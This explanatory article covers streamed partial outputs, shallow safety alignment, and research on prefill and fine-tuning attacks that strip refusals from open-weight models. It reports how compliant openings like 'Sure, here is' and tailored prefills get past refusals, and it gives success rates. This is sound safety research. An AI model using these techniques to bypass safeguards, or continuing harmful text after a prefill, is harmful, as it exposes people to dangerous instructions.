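# Safety of partial outputs: when people and programs see a language model's text before it is finished

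## How a response is written, released and judged

Large language models, the programs behind chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude, write their responses a piece at a time, and most services show readers the text while the model is still writing. The safety of partial outputs concerns what people and programs receive during that time. A model may start to answer a dangerous request and refuse only several sentences later, or a filter may find harmful text after the reader already has it. Developers mostly train and test models on finished responses, and a finished response can pass a test even if harmful text was sent before it was complete.

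### One token at a time

A model reads and writes text in tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens of English come to about 75 words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, each with its own number. In Anthropic's beginners' lesson *Tokens*, the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." breaks into five tokens: "The", "token", "izer", "rocks" and the full stop. Using one token per character would take 20 tokens and make the model slow, while using one per word or punctuation mark would take four but require a vocabulary that includes rare words like "tokenizer".

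To write a response, the model takes the request and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the request plus everything written so far. That text so far, from the first token of the response to the current one, is the prefix. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, a paper on checking responses sentence by sentence, write the procedure like this (slightly simplified):

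$$y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before it, and $T$ is the step at which the response ends. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every factor in that product depends on the tokens before it, so a model can behave very differently at the start of a response than in the middle. Suppose a model opens with a refusal in 99 of 100 responses to dangerous requests. In the remaining response it opens with "Sure, here is", and after that opening it goes on to refuse only one time in ten. The model complies with only 0.9% of dangerous requests overall, but it complies in 90% of the responses that open with "Sure, here is".

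Ordinary decoding only appends tokens. Each step produces a distribution over the next token only, so at step 60 the model cannot change token 40. It can write "Actually, that was wrong", but token 40 stays in the text, and every later step still conditions on it. Some decoding methods do delete and rewrite, but even they cannot take back a token that the server has already sent.

### Streaming, and who receives the text

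A service can wait until a response is finished before showing it to anyone. By default, OpenAI's interface for developers generates the entire output and then sends it in one piece. The alternative is streaming, in which the server sends the response while the model is still writing it.

Developers stream responses mostly to shorten the wait before the reader sees any text. At 50 tokens a second, a 1,000-token response takes 20 seconds, and without streaming the reader sees nothing until it is finished. Streaming doesn't change the total time, but it lets the reader start reading almost from the beginning. Engineers therefore track the time to first token, which Anthropic's *Reducing latency* defines as the time from sending the prompt to the first token of the response.

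Reasoning models write out internal reasoning before the answer. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of measurements from a benchmarking firm, the wait for the first token of the answer ranges from about 3 seconds at the model's lowest effort setting to about 200 seconds at its highest. Streaming the answer does not shorten that wait. Some services fill it by streaming the reasoning, or a summary of it, so the reader sees a second kind of unfinished text before the answer begins.

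A server may send text in pieces that break off in the middle of a sentence or a word. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* includes the example fragment "ello frien". When the model calls a tool, such as a program that looks up the weather, its instructions to the tool also arrive in fragments, such as a city name cut off at "San Fra". In its documentation on streaming output, Anthropic lists as a known limitation that structured data arrives in fragments that no program has yet validated.

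The recipient of a response is a person in a chat window, but elsewhere it is often a program that reads the text aloud, displays it in a web page, passes it to another model or carries out an instruction in it. Copies are also stored. Anthropic advises developers whose connection fails partway through a response to save the text that arrived and ask the model to continue from there, so a partial response can remain after the original exchange ends and later be used as input.

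An application can stream a response over the network without showing partial text. Anthropic's software libraries can receive a stream, collect the fragments and give the developer only the complete message. Developers use this for very long responses, where an idle connection might time out. Safety depends on when the text reaches a person or program that can use it, which the application controls.

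### How models learn to refuse

A new language model has learned to predict text from a very large collection, and will continue a dangerous text about as readily as a harmless one. Developers change this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) name three typical techniques in *From Judgment to Interference*. In refusal training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and raise the probability of each token in the refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to reward the first model's responses. Direct preference optimization uses the same kind of comparison without the second model, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected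 one.

With the two techniques that use preferences, the judgment usually falls on the response as a whole. Reinforcement learning in its simplest form looks for a model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y_{1:T}) \,\big]$$

where $r$ is a single number for all $T$ tokens. (Practical versions add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.) If a response consists of two paragraphs of dangerous instructions and then an apology, one number has to cover both, and whether that number is high or low depends on what the raters made of the mixture. The objective has no term for how the text stood at token 150. Refusal training does work token by token, but its standard examples refuse from the first word, so the model gets little practice at stopping once it has begun. This helps to explain shallow alignment, in which safety training changes a model's behaviour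 mainly in its first few tokens.

Because trained refusals sometimes fail, many services add a guard classifier, which scores text as safe or unsafe. The guard is either a separate model or a small probe that reads the main model's internal activity. Li and colleagues distinguish full detection, where the guard reads the finished response, from partial detection, where it can stop the response midway. With full detection, a service must either show text immediately and remove harmful text after it has reached the reader, or make everyone wait for the check.

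Safety checks still usually run after a response is complete, which is called full detection. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a technical report presenting a guard for streamed text, describes this approach as typical, suitable for bulk auditing and inadequate for interactive use. When a developer requests moderation scores along with a response, OpenAI sends them only after the full output. It also cautions developers that partial text may be harder to evaluate.

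Yu and colleagues treat the timing of checks as a schedule, which ranges from running the guard after every token, at steps $1, 2, \dots, T$, to running it once, at step $T$. For a 400-token response, these extremes mean 400 checks or one. A guard that runs at every step often has to judge an incomplete thought. Waiting until the end gives it the whole context, but by then it is too late to block text the service has already sent.

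### Two definitions of a safe response

Let $s(x, y_{1:t})$ be a score between 0 and 1 for how harmful the first $t$ tokens of a response are, given the request, and let $\theta$ be the highest score that counts as acceptable. A response is safe at the response level if

$$s(x, y_{1:T}) \le \theta$$

For the other definition, let $R$ be the set of steps at which the service released text. If the service sends every token as the model writes it, $R$ contains every step from 1 to $T$. If it sends the response in one piece, $R$ contains only $T$. A response is safe at the prefix level if

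$$\max_{t \in R} \; s(x, y_{1:t}) \le \theta$$

so the worst moment counts, whatever came after it. Without streaming the two definitions coincide. With streaming, neither implies the other.

Suppose a model answers a question about cleaning products: "Bleach and ammonia make a strong cleaner when you mix them. Many people believe this, and it is dangerously wrong, because the mixture gives off toxic gas." The whole response is good safety advice and might score 0.1. The first sentence alone encourages people to mix the two chemicals and might score 0.8. With $\theta$ at 0.5, the response is safe at the response level and unsafe at the prefix level. A late refusal, where the model gives harmful text first and declines afterwards, can produce the same pattern if the judge of the finished response gives much weight to its ending.

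The converse failure, in which a response is safe at the prefix level but unsafe at the response level, requires the service to release less than the model wrote. Suppose the model writes 300 tokens and the harm starts at token 120, but the service checks text before releasing it and releases only the first 100 tokens. The full response scores 0.9, but every released prefix scores close to zero and nobody receives anything harmful. If the service releases the whole response and the same score applies to prefixes and finished text, then $T$ is in $R$ and the maximum includes the final score, so a response that is safe at the prefix level must also be safe at the response level. Prefix-level safety is therefore the stricter standard for a service that streams everything.

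A prefix of a harmful response is not always harmful itself. The easiest way to label prefixes would be to copy the verdict on the finished response to all of them, but *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which introduces a guard for streamed text, points out that harmful responses often begin with words like "I" or "The", which would then be marked as unsafe. A large part of a harmful response is usually harmless. Li and colleagues built a dataset of about 29,000 requests and responses and had a language model label the sentences. In the harmful responses to harmful requests, it labelled 46% of the sentences as harmful.

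*Predict, Don't React* scores a prefix by what is likely to follow from it:

$$V^*(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y}}\big[\, O(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde{y}) \,\big]$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is a possible continuation, the double bar joins it to the prefix, and $O$ is a judge that scores the completed text. If three in ten continuations of "Sure, here is how" are fully harmful and the other seven are harmless, the value of that prefix is 0.3. This value is useful for deciding whether to let the model continue, but it does not measure what a reader has already received, since "Sure, here is how" contains nothing dangerous by itself. The score $s$ in the definitions above therefore measures what the prefix already contains.

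### Four seconds of text

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, starts answering a dangerous request, and switches to a refusal at token 200. By then it has been writing for four seconds, and about 150 words are on the screen.

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about four words a second. At that speed, the reader has read about 16 of the 150 words when the refusal begins. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so most would have read between 12 and 20 words.

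The inputs are rough, but changing them has little effect on the result. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 62 tokens a second, so 200 tokens take 3.2 seconds, in which the reader manages about 13 words. The number of words on the screen is less certain. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4.7's tokenizer produces up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before from the same text, depending on the content. On that basis, 200 tokens might be only about 110 words, which would still put the model far ahead of the reader.

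The estimate of 16 words applies to a person who reads from the top at an ordinary pace and isn't trying to keep the text. If the service leaves the text in place, that person can finish all 150 words in about 38 seconds, even if a refusal follows. Someone looking for one quantity in a recipe is scanning, which Brysbaert treats as distinct from reading. Brysbaert cites an older estimate of 650 words a minute for scanning, or about 43 words in the four seconds. Reading speed hardly matters for a person who set out to get the harmful text, because they can copy it or save the stream.

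A program receiving the stream also has all 150 words by the time the refusal begins. If it acts on fragments as they arrive, it may already have acted on most of them.

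## Why safety training mostly shapes the opening words

Safety-trained models tend to refuse in the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases. They argued that the models' safety depends mostly on these openings, because training changes the first few tokens a model writes and leaves the rest of its behaviour close to what it was. They called this shallow safety alignment. Other researchers had already noticed that fine-tuning changes the start of a text most, but this paper linked the pattern to refusals and used it to explain several known attacks.

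### A refusal phrase in an untrained model

The first evidence comes from base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. On the 330 requests in a benchmark called HEx-PHI, base Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time and base Gemma-7B 85.4%. Qi and colleagues then ran the requests again, but began each response with a typical refusal phrase and let the base model continue.

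| Opening supplied | Harmful responses, base Llama-2-7B | Harmful responses, base Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the five-word phrase supplied, the base Gemma model had a slightly lower rate of harmful responses than its safety-trained version had without it (2.1%). The safety-trained Llama model's rate was 0%. The scoring was lenient, since GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as harmful, but the same rule applied with and without the phrase.

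People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to give the instructions they were asked for, and a base model learns this pattern by learning to predict text. Safety training therefore only has to raise the probability of a refusal phrase at the start, because the base model will then write the rest of the refusal.

### The gap between the two models, token by token

The shortcut would work, but that doesn't prove trained models rely on it. To find out, Qi and colleagues compared each trained model with its base at every position in a response. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each token in the vocabulary, take the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the base model's. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the trained model's probabilities:

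$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the trained model gives them probabilities of 95% and 5%, and the base model gives them 5% and 95%, the divergence is 2.65. If the trained model gives them 60% and 40%, and the base model gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.02. It is zero when both models give the same probabilities.

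To test how a model behaves in the middle of a harmful answer, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers rather than refusals to all 330 requests. They generated them with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then gave the same answers to the trained model and the base model and computed the divergence between the two models' predictions at each token. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, which means that once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model predicts the next token much as the base model does.

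In an extreme case, training could push the probability of a harmful response's first token to 0 and leave that of every later token at 1. The probability of the whole response, which is the product of these, would be 0, so a test in which the model writes its own opening would find no fault. But anyone who inserted the first token by other means would get the rest. The real models were less extreme, but they produced harmful text more than half the time once enough of a harmful answer was in place.

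### Why the later tokens change so little

Ordinary safety training doesn't teach a model to recover after it has begun a harmful response. Refusal examples begin with the refusal, because people don't naturally write two sentences of bomb-making instructions and then apologise. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses, but a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward almost never penalises what it would do after one. Qi and colleagues therefore proposed constructing examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, and training on them.

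*Shallow Preference Signals*, by a different group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), reports that in preference data, too, the signal separating a preferred response from a rejected one often lies in the early tokens.

Two papers from 2026 try to derive shallowness from the mathematics of training. Both concern the gradient, which sets how far and in which direction each training step moves the model's weights. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from predictability. Refusal training lowers the loss $-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for each token of an example refusal. If $z_v$ is the raw score that the model gives to token $v$ before turning scores into probabilities, then

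$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}\big[-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] = p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \mathbf{1}[v = y_t]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.02, training pushes its score up with a force of 0.98. If the probability is already 0.99, the force is 0.01. A base model seldom opens with "I cannot", so the push there is strong. After "I cannot fulfill your", the next token is much easier to predict, and there is less left to learn.

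Lyu and colleagues prove this formally for refusal training and direct preference optimization (DPO). They assume that every training response has a point after which the base model gives each next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. They also assume that the model's outputs don't change too sharply when its weights change, and that the training steps are small enough given their number. Under these assumptions, the model's next-token probabilities after that point stay close to the base model's throughout training.

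The paper acknowledges that real text does not meet the proof's main assumption. In its tests of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response, the probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions and then levelled off at roughly 0.5. At that value, the training signal on the correct token is still half its maximum, and the proof's bound is so loose that any distribution satisfies it. The measurements therefore support the claim that the signal is weaker on later tokens, but not that it vanishes.

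*ConfPO* (2025), which concerns preference training in general, independently supports the weaker claim. Training only on tokens the model gave low probability worked better than training on all tokens, while training only on high-probability tokens brought no gain.

Predictability can't be the whole explanation, though. The later tokens of an example refusal only continue the refusal, so a stronger training signal on them would mainly make the model better at finishing refusals. To learn to stop halfway through a harmful answer, a model needs harmful text in its training. DPO supplies some, since the rejected response is often harmful, but standard refusal training does not.

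Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers harm instead of predictability. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response given its first $t$ tokens, which is in essence the value that *Predict, Don't React* assigns to a prefix. The gradient of the expected harm is then a sum over positions:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

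Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the change in the weights that makes token $y_t$ more likely. The covariance measures how closely the choice of token is related to the expected harm. If every possible token at position $t$ leads to the same expected harm, that position contributes nothing.

The model in the earlier example opens with a refusal in 99 of 100 responses to dangerous requests, but complies nine times in ten after opening with "Sure, here is". Before the first word, the expected harm is 0.009. A refusal lowers it to 0, and "Sure, here is" raises it to 0.9. The rest of the response then moves it from 0.9 to either 0 or 1. Young measures each position's influence by its share of the variance in harm. In this example, the opening accounts for 90% and everything later for 10%. Both amounts of variance shrink as bad openings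 become rarer, so as the model gets better at opening with a refusal, it learns less about what to do after a bad opening.

Young defines the harm horizon as the point after which no token can change the harm score, and proves that positions beyond it contribute exactly zero to this gradient. The paper concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well they are optimized. That conclusion is too strong for the model in the example, where a late refusal still changes the outcome and later tokens still get a small signal. The proof also assumes that the harm score is fixed and known, but in practice the score comes from a reward model that makes errors. Finally, the proof averages over responses written by the model being trained, while DPO usually trains on stored pairs.

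Young also shows that, if training can adjust each position separately, the KL divergence at each position should follow that position's influence on harm. Real models, however, use the same weights at every position, so a change meant for the opening also disturbs later tokens. In an appendix, Young shows that this disturbance is uncorrelated with harm beyond the harm horizon. High divergence late in a response may therefore be a side effect with no bearing on safety. A better test of depth would also measure how likely the model is to start refusing after a harmful prefix.

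### Measurements on newer models

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found broadly the same pattern in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. The divergence between the base and trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B was about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at later ones. They attribute the decline to weaker gradients at later positions, partly because early tokens influence everything that follows, but they do not prove this. The later value is well above zero, but much of the difference between the models may be stylistic, since the tokens that the base model favoured more than the trained one did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.

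The choice of training method matters a good deal. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, applied DPO to versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that had lost their built-in safety behaviour. They then took 200 harmful responses and compared the probability of each token before and after training. Between tokens 20 and 100, ordinary DPO had lowered the logarithm of that probability by 3.3 on average, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. (Their own method, which orders the training examples by difficulty, reached 9.0.)

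An effect that large is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "a few tokens deep". DPO lowers the probability of whole harmful responses, including their later tokens, so its effect should extend further into a response than that of refusal training. However, the 200 responses came from a held-out part of the same collection as the training data, which favours the method. A model can also avoid one wording of a dangerous instruction and still produce another.

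Safety training may also change models more deeply when they reason before answering. *SAVeR²* (2026), which uses the model's own reasoning for safety training, reports that divergence stays high throughout the response on safety data and low on general data. But *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still treats shallowness as a fact about aligned models, and uses it by training the model to write a short safety decision before its reply.

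All these comparisons require a model's full next-token probabilities before and after safety training, which outside researchers can get only for open models. The Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi models tested have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results provide little direct evidence about the largest commercial models. The comparisons also measure what a model writes, which can differ from what its internal activity contains. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this activity still differs between harmful and harmless text deep in a response.

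Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth is the right way to describe the problem. They took refusals, cut them off at a random point and inserted the first words of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it went on to produce harmful text more than 75% of the time. In their view, a model tends to continue in whatever direction the text last took, and the opening is only one of the places where someone can change that direction. A model trained to keep refusing for longer could still fail this test.

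### Fine-tuning undoes the opening first

Large gradients on the first tokens also make safety training easy to reverse. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The model gave harmful responses to 1.5% of the test requests before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The safety-trained model gives the first tokens of a harmful answer a very low probability, so the loss and gradient are much larger there than on later tokens. Fine-tuning changed the model's probabilities most at the start of the response.

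Fine-tuning on harmless data can do similar damage. Ten steps on Samsum, a collection of dialogues with summaries, raised the harmful rate from 1.5% to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. Ten steps on a collection of database queries raised it to 13.6%. Qi and colleagues trace this to the stock phrases that the model uses for harmless requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!". The new examples begin with the answer instead, so the first tokens again have very large gradients. They hypothesize that the resulting updates also disrupt the refusal phrases, which occupy the same positions.

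To test whether the first tokens really were the weak point, they protected those tokens during fine-tuning. They multiplied the gradient of each token by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, $p_\theta$ is the model under fine-tuning and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the protection. The weight starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. Once it is ten times as likely, the weight is about 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$, but still 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$.

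Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After full training on the harmful examples, the harmful rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 0.1 at every position it was 86.2%, so protecting the first five tokens accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Using 2 at every position lowered the rate to 0.5%, but the model then learned less from harmless data. It scored 92.6% on database queries, against 99.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. It solved only 2.1% of school mathematics problems, against 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 25.5% before any fine-tuning. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) pursues a related idea but chooses which tokens to protect by word instead of position, selecting those whose probabilities differ most between Qwen2.5-7B and its safety-trained version.

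The protected runs also had a warm-up, in which the step size rose gradually over the first ten steps. On the harmful examples, warm-up alone didn't help (89.4%), while the protection alone brought the rate to 29.1%. On Samsum, the protection alone made almost no difference (23.1%, against 23.4% for ordinary fine-tuning), while warm-up alone lowered the rate to 3.8%. With harmless data, most of the damage therefore seems to come from a few oversized steps at the beginning, and a developer can avoid much of it by starting with smaller ones.

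## Prefilling: when someone else writes the start of the answer

Prefilling means writing the start of a response and letting the model continue from there. Qi and colleagues prefilled base models with "I apologize, but I cannot". An attacker instead supplies an opening that complies with the request. If a model's refusals depend mostly on its opening words, this can often prevent the refusal.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define a prefill attack as overriding the first $k$ steps of writing. The attacker fixes the tokens $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model samples its first token at step $k+1$:

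$$y_{k+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

From there the model writes as usual. Without a prefill, the chance of a harmful response is an average over every opening the model might write:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_{y_{1:k}} p(y_{1:k} \mid x)\; P(\text{harm} \mid x, y_{1:k})$$

A prefill replaces this sum with a single term. In the earlier example, supplying "Sure, here is" would raise the rate from 0.9% to 90% for the same model and request.

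### Ordinary uses, and who can prefill

Developers have used prefilling for years as a convenience. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide, recommended it for controlling the format of a response. Data in JSON, a format that programs read, often begins with an opening brace, so a developer who supplies the brace gets the data without an introductory sentence. In role-play, supplying the character's name helps keep the model in character. In another of the guide's examples, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour and the developer writes the start of an answer that names green and stops at "because", so the model has to give reasons for a choice it didn't make.

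Developers also used prefilling to continue interrupted responses and, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, to avoid unnecessary refusals. That last use works the same way as the attack, and only the request is different.

A conversation reaches a model as a list of messages, each labelled as the user's or the model's. Where a provider allows prefilling, a developer can end the list with an unfinished message under the model's label, but a person typing into a chat window usually can't. Someone who runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can prefill without a provider's permission because their own software assembles all the text the model reads.

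### Fifty open models and 23 kinds of prefill

Most earlier studies of prefilling covered a few models and a few openings. Struppek and colleagues, at the non-profit FAR.AI, tested 50 open-weight models from six providers. Their 179 requests were all unambiguously harmful and focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They defined 23 kinds of prefill, from a generic phrase of agreement to longer passages written for each request, and used five variants of each kind. A language model with its refusals removed wrote most of the prefills. This gave 115 prefilled attempts per request, or 20,585 responses per model.

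Two guard classifiers judged the responses without seeing the prefills. One rated from 0 to 5 how much a response would help someone do harm, and the other labelled it harmful or harmless. An attempt counted as a success only if the rating was at least 4 and the label was "harmful". As a baseline, the researchers also sent every request 115 times with no prefill.

They report two success rates. For the first, they take the most effective kind of prefill for each model and count a request as a success if any of that kind's five variants worked. For the second, they count a request as a success if any of the 115 attempts worked.

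Among six large recent models, the most effective single kind of prefill succeeded on about 32% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, which reasons before answering, and 74% for GLM-4.7. It succeeded on more than 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and the version of Qwen3-Next that answers without reasoning first. With all 23 kinds available, the rate came close to 100% for nearly every model and reached 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

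DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests with no prefill, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more consistently without one, and prefilling made a much larger difference for them.

Success depended heavily on the wording of the prefill. Averaged over the six models, a generic phrase of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, one that named the task on 47.1%, and the best kind of prefill on 73.7%. No kind was reliable on every model. One of the three strongest overall succeeded on 96.1% of requests to one model and 11.7% to another. A developer who tests a model with only one stock phrase could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

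### The effect of counting the best of many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 2%, five attempts give a success rate of 9.6%, and 115 attempts give 90%. A rate of 74% over five attempts corresponds to about 24% for a single one. This conversion is rough because real attempts on the same request are not independent, but a rate near 100% over 115 attempts doesn't mean that a prefill nearly always works on any one attempt.

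The baseline deals with part of this problem, since it allows the same number of attempts and chooses its best group of five in the same way. But it repeats one prompt 115 times, while the attack tries 115 different texts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of prefilling from the effect of variety.

Judging errors accumulate too. If both judges wrongly agreed that a response was harmful in one case out of 200, about 44% of requests would show at least one false success after 115 attempts. The baseline is a weak check on this, because plain refusals are easier to judge than rambling half-answers. Struppek and colleagues read some of the responses themselves and found a small number of errors in both directions, but they don't think these affect the overall trends. They did not check whether the harmful instructions were factually correct.

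Someone running the model on their own computer can easily make 115 attempts, so the higher rate is realistic for them, provided they can tell a good answer from a bad one. The single-attempt rate is more useful for estimating what happens when a prefill reaches a model once.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Struppek and colleagues compared models of different sizes within five families and found that larger ones were generally no more resistant. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the larger models were more vulnerable. But the comparison used the success rate over all 115 attempts, which is close to 100% for most models, so two models could both score 99% even if a single attempt succeeded much more often on one than on the other.

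For reasoning models, the main test placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. When an attack succeeded, most of these models wrote nearly all the harmful text in their reasoning, and often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted such responses as successes because the reasoning typically contained well-organised instructions or working code. That rule is right for a model running on someone's own computer, where the user can read the reasoning. On a service that hides the reasoning and shows only the refusal, the same response would not expose anyone to harm.

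GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, resisted prefills in its reasoning fairly well, with only 25% of requests succeeding even after all 115 attempts. When the prefill bypassed the reasoning and began the final answer, at least 99% succeeded, and the figure of more than 90% given above comes from this second set-up. Bypassing the reasoning also made the model less capable. It scored 96.2% on a set of mathematics problems without a prefill, and 10 to 54 points lower with one, depending on the kind of prefill. Many harmful requests depend more on facts than on calculation, though, so this loss of capability may do little to reduce the harm.

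The researchers also wrote prefills tailored to particular models, with little tuning. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, this raised the success rate of a single kind of prefill from about 32% to 54.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, a tailored prefill succeeded 92.2% of the time and lowered the model's mathematics score by only 4.8 points. Resistance to a fixed list of generic prefills is therefore an upper estimate of how safe a model is.

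### The same words in a different place

An attacker could also put the persuasive text at the end of the request, where any user can write. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared the two positions in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (This Huawei group is different from the Li and colleagues who studied full and partial detection.) They tested 32 open models, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on harmful requests from five standard collections. For each request, another model wrote a passage imitating a model that has begun to reason towards complying. The researchers placed this passage either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the response, so the only difference was whether it came before or after the marker that opens the model's turn.

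Placing the stronger version of the passage at the end of the request raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points when models answered directly and by 2.8 when they reasoned first. Placing it at the start of the response raised the rate by 41.4 and 34.6 points, respectively. In the most extreme case, the rate for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to how models are trained. Safety training includes many manipulative requests, which the model learns to refuse, but it seldom includes manipulative text in the model's own turn. Fine-tuning also trains the model only on the tokens of the response, so the model treats whatever follows the marker as text to continue. This explanation fits the earlier account of shallow alignment, although comparing positions doesn't by itself show that training causes the gap.

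Reasoning helped in this study too, but less on average than it did for some individual models. On one collection, attacks on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 0% of the time when it reasoned and 35.2% of the time when it answered directly. Averaged over all the models, reasoning lowered the stronger prefix attack's success rate by only 5.8 percentage points. In one set of results for nine reasoning models, the judge found harmful text in 32.5% of prefilled responses but in only 16.6% of final answers. So in about 16% of responses, the harmful text was only in the reasoning, and it would reach someone only if the service displayed the reasoning.

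The Huawei results also agree that size gives no protection. In most of the families tested, larger models were somewhat more vulnerable.

### What happens inside the model

A prefill could work by obscuring that a request is harmful, or the model could represent the harm clearly and comply anyway. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined the internal activity of small open models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B, to find out which happens.

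Kwon trained a probe on the activity at the last token of the request. In all four models in the main comparison, it separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. A prefill can't change this result, because activity at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, and the prefill comes after the request. Kwon acknowledges that the representation of harm therefore stays intact by construction, and that the experiment shows it was strong to begin with.

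Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request without a prefill, but only 3 in 100 when its answer began with "Sure, here is". The requests it complied with had an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1, against 0.055 for harmless requests, so it had not mistaken them for harmless. With a weaker prefill, which led to 41 refusals and 29 compliant responses, the harm score was only a moderately good predictor of which requests the model would refuse (an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model's representation of harm therefore still has some influence on its response, but a strong prefill outweighs it.

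To see how the prefill keeps influencing the answer, Kwon blocked attention from roughly the first nine generated tokens back to the prefill. Attention is the mechanism through which a model uses earlier tokens to compute the next one. As a control, Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

| Links cut in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusals | Responses with harmful content |
|---|---|---|
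| None | 3% | 51% |
| Early response to prefill | 24% | 18% |
| Late response to prefill | 4% | 53% |
| Early response to other text (control) | 1% | 50% |

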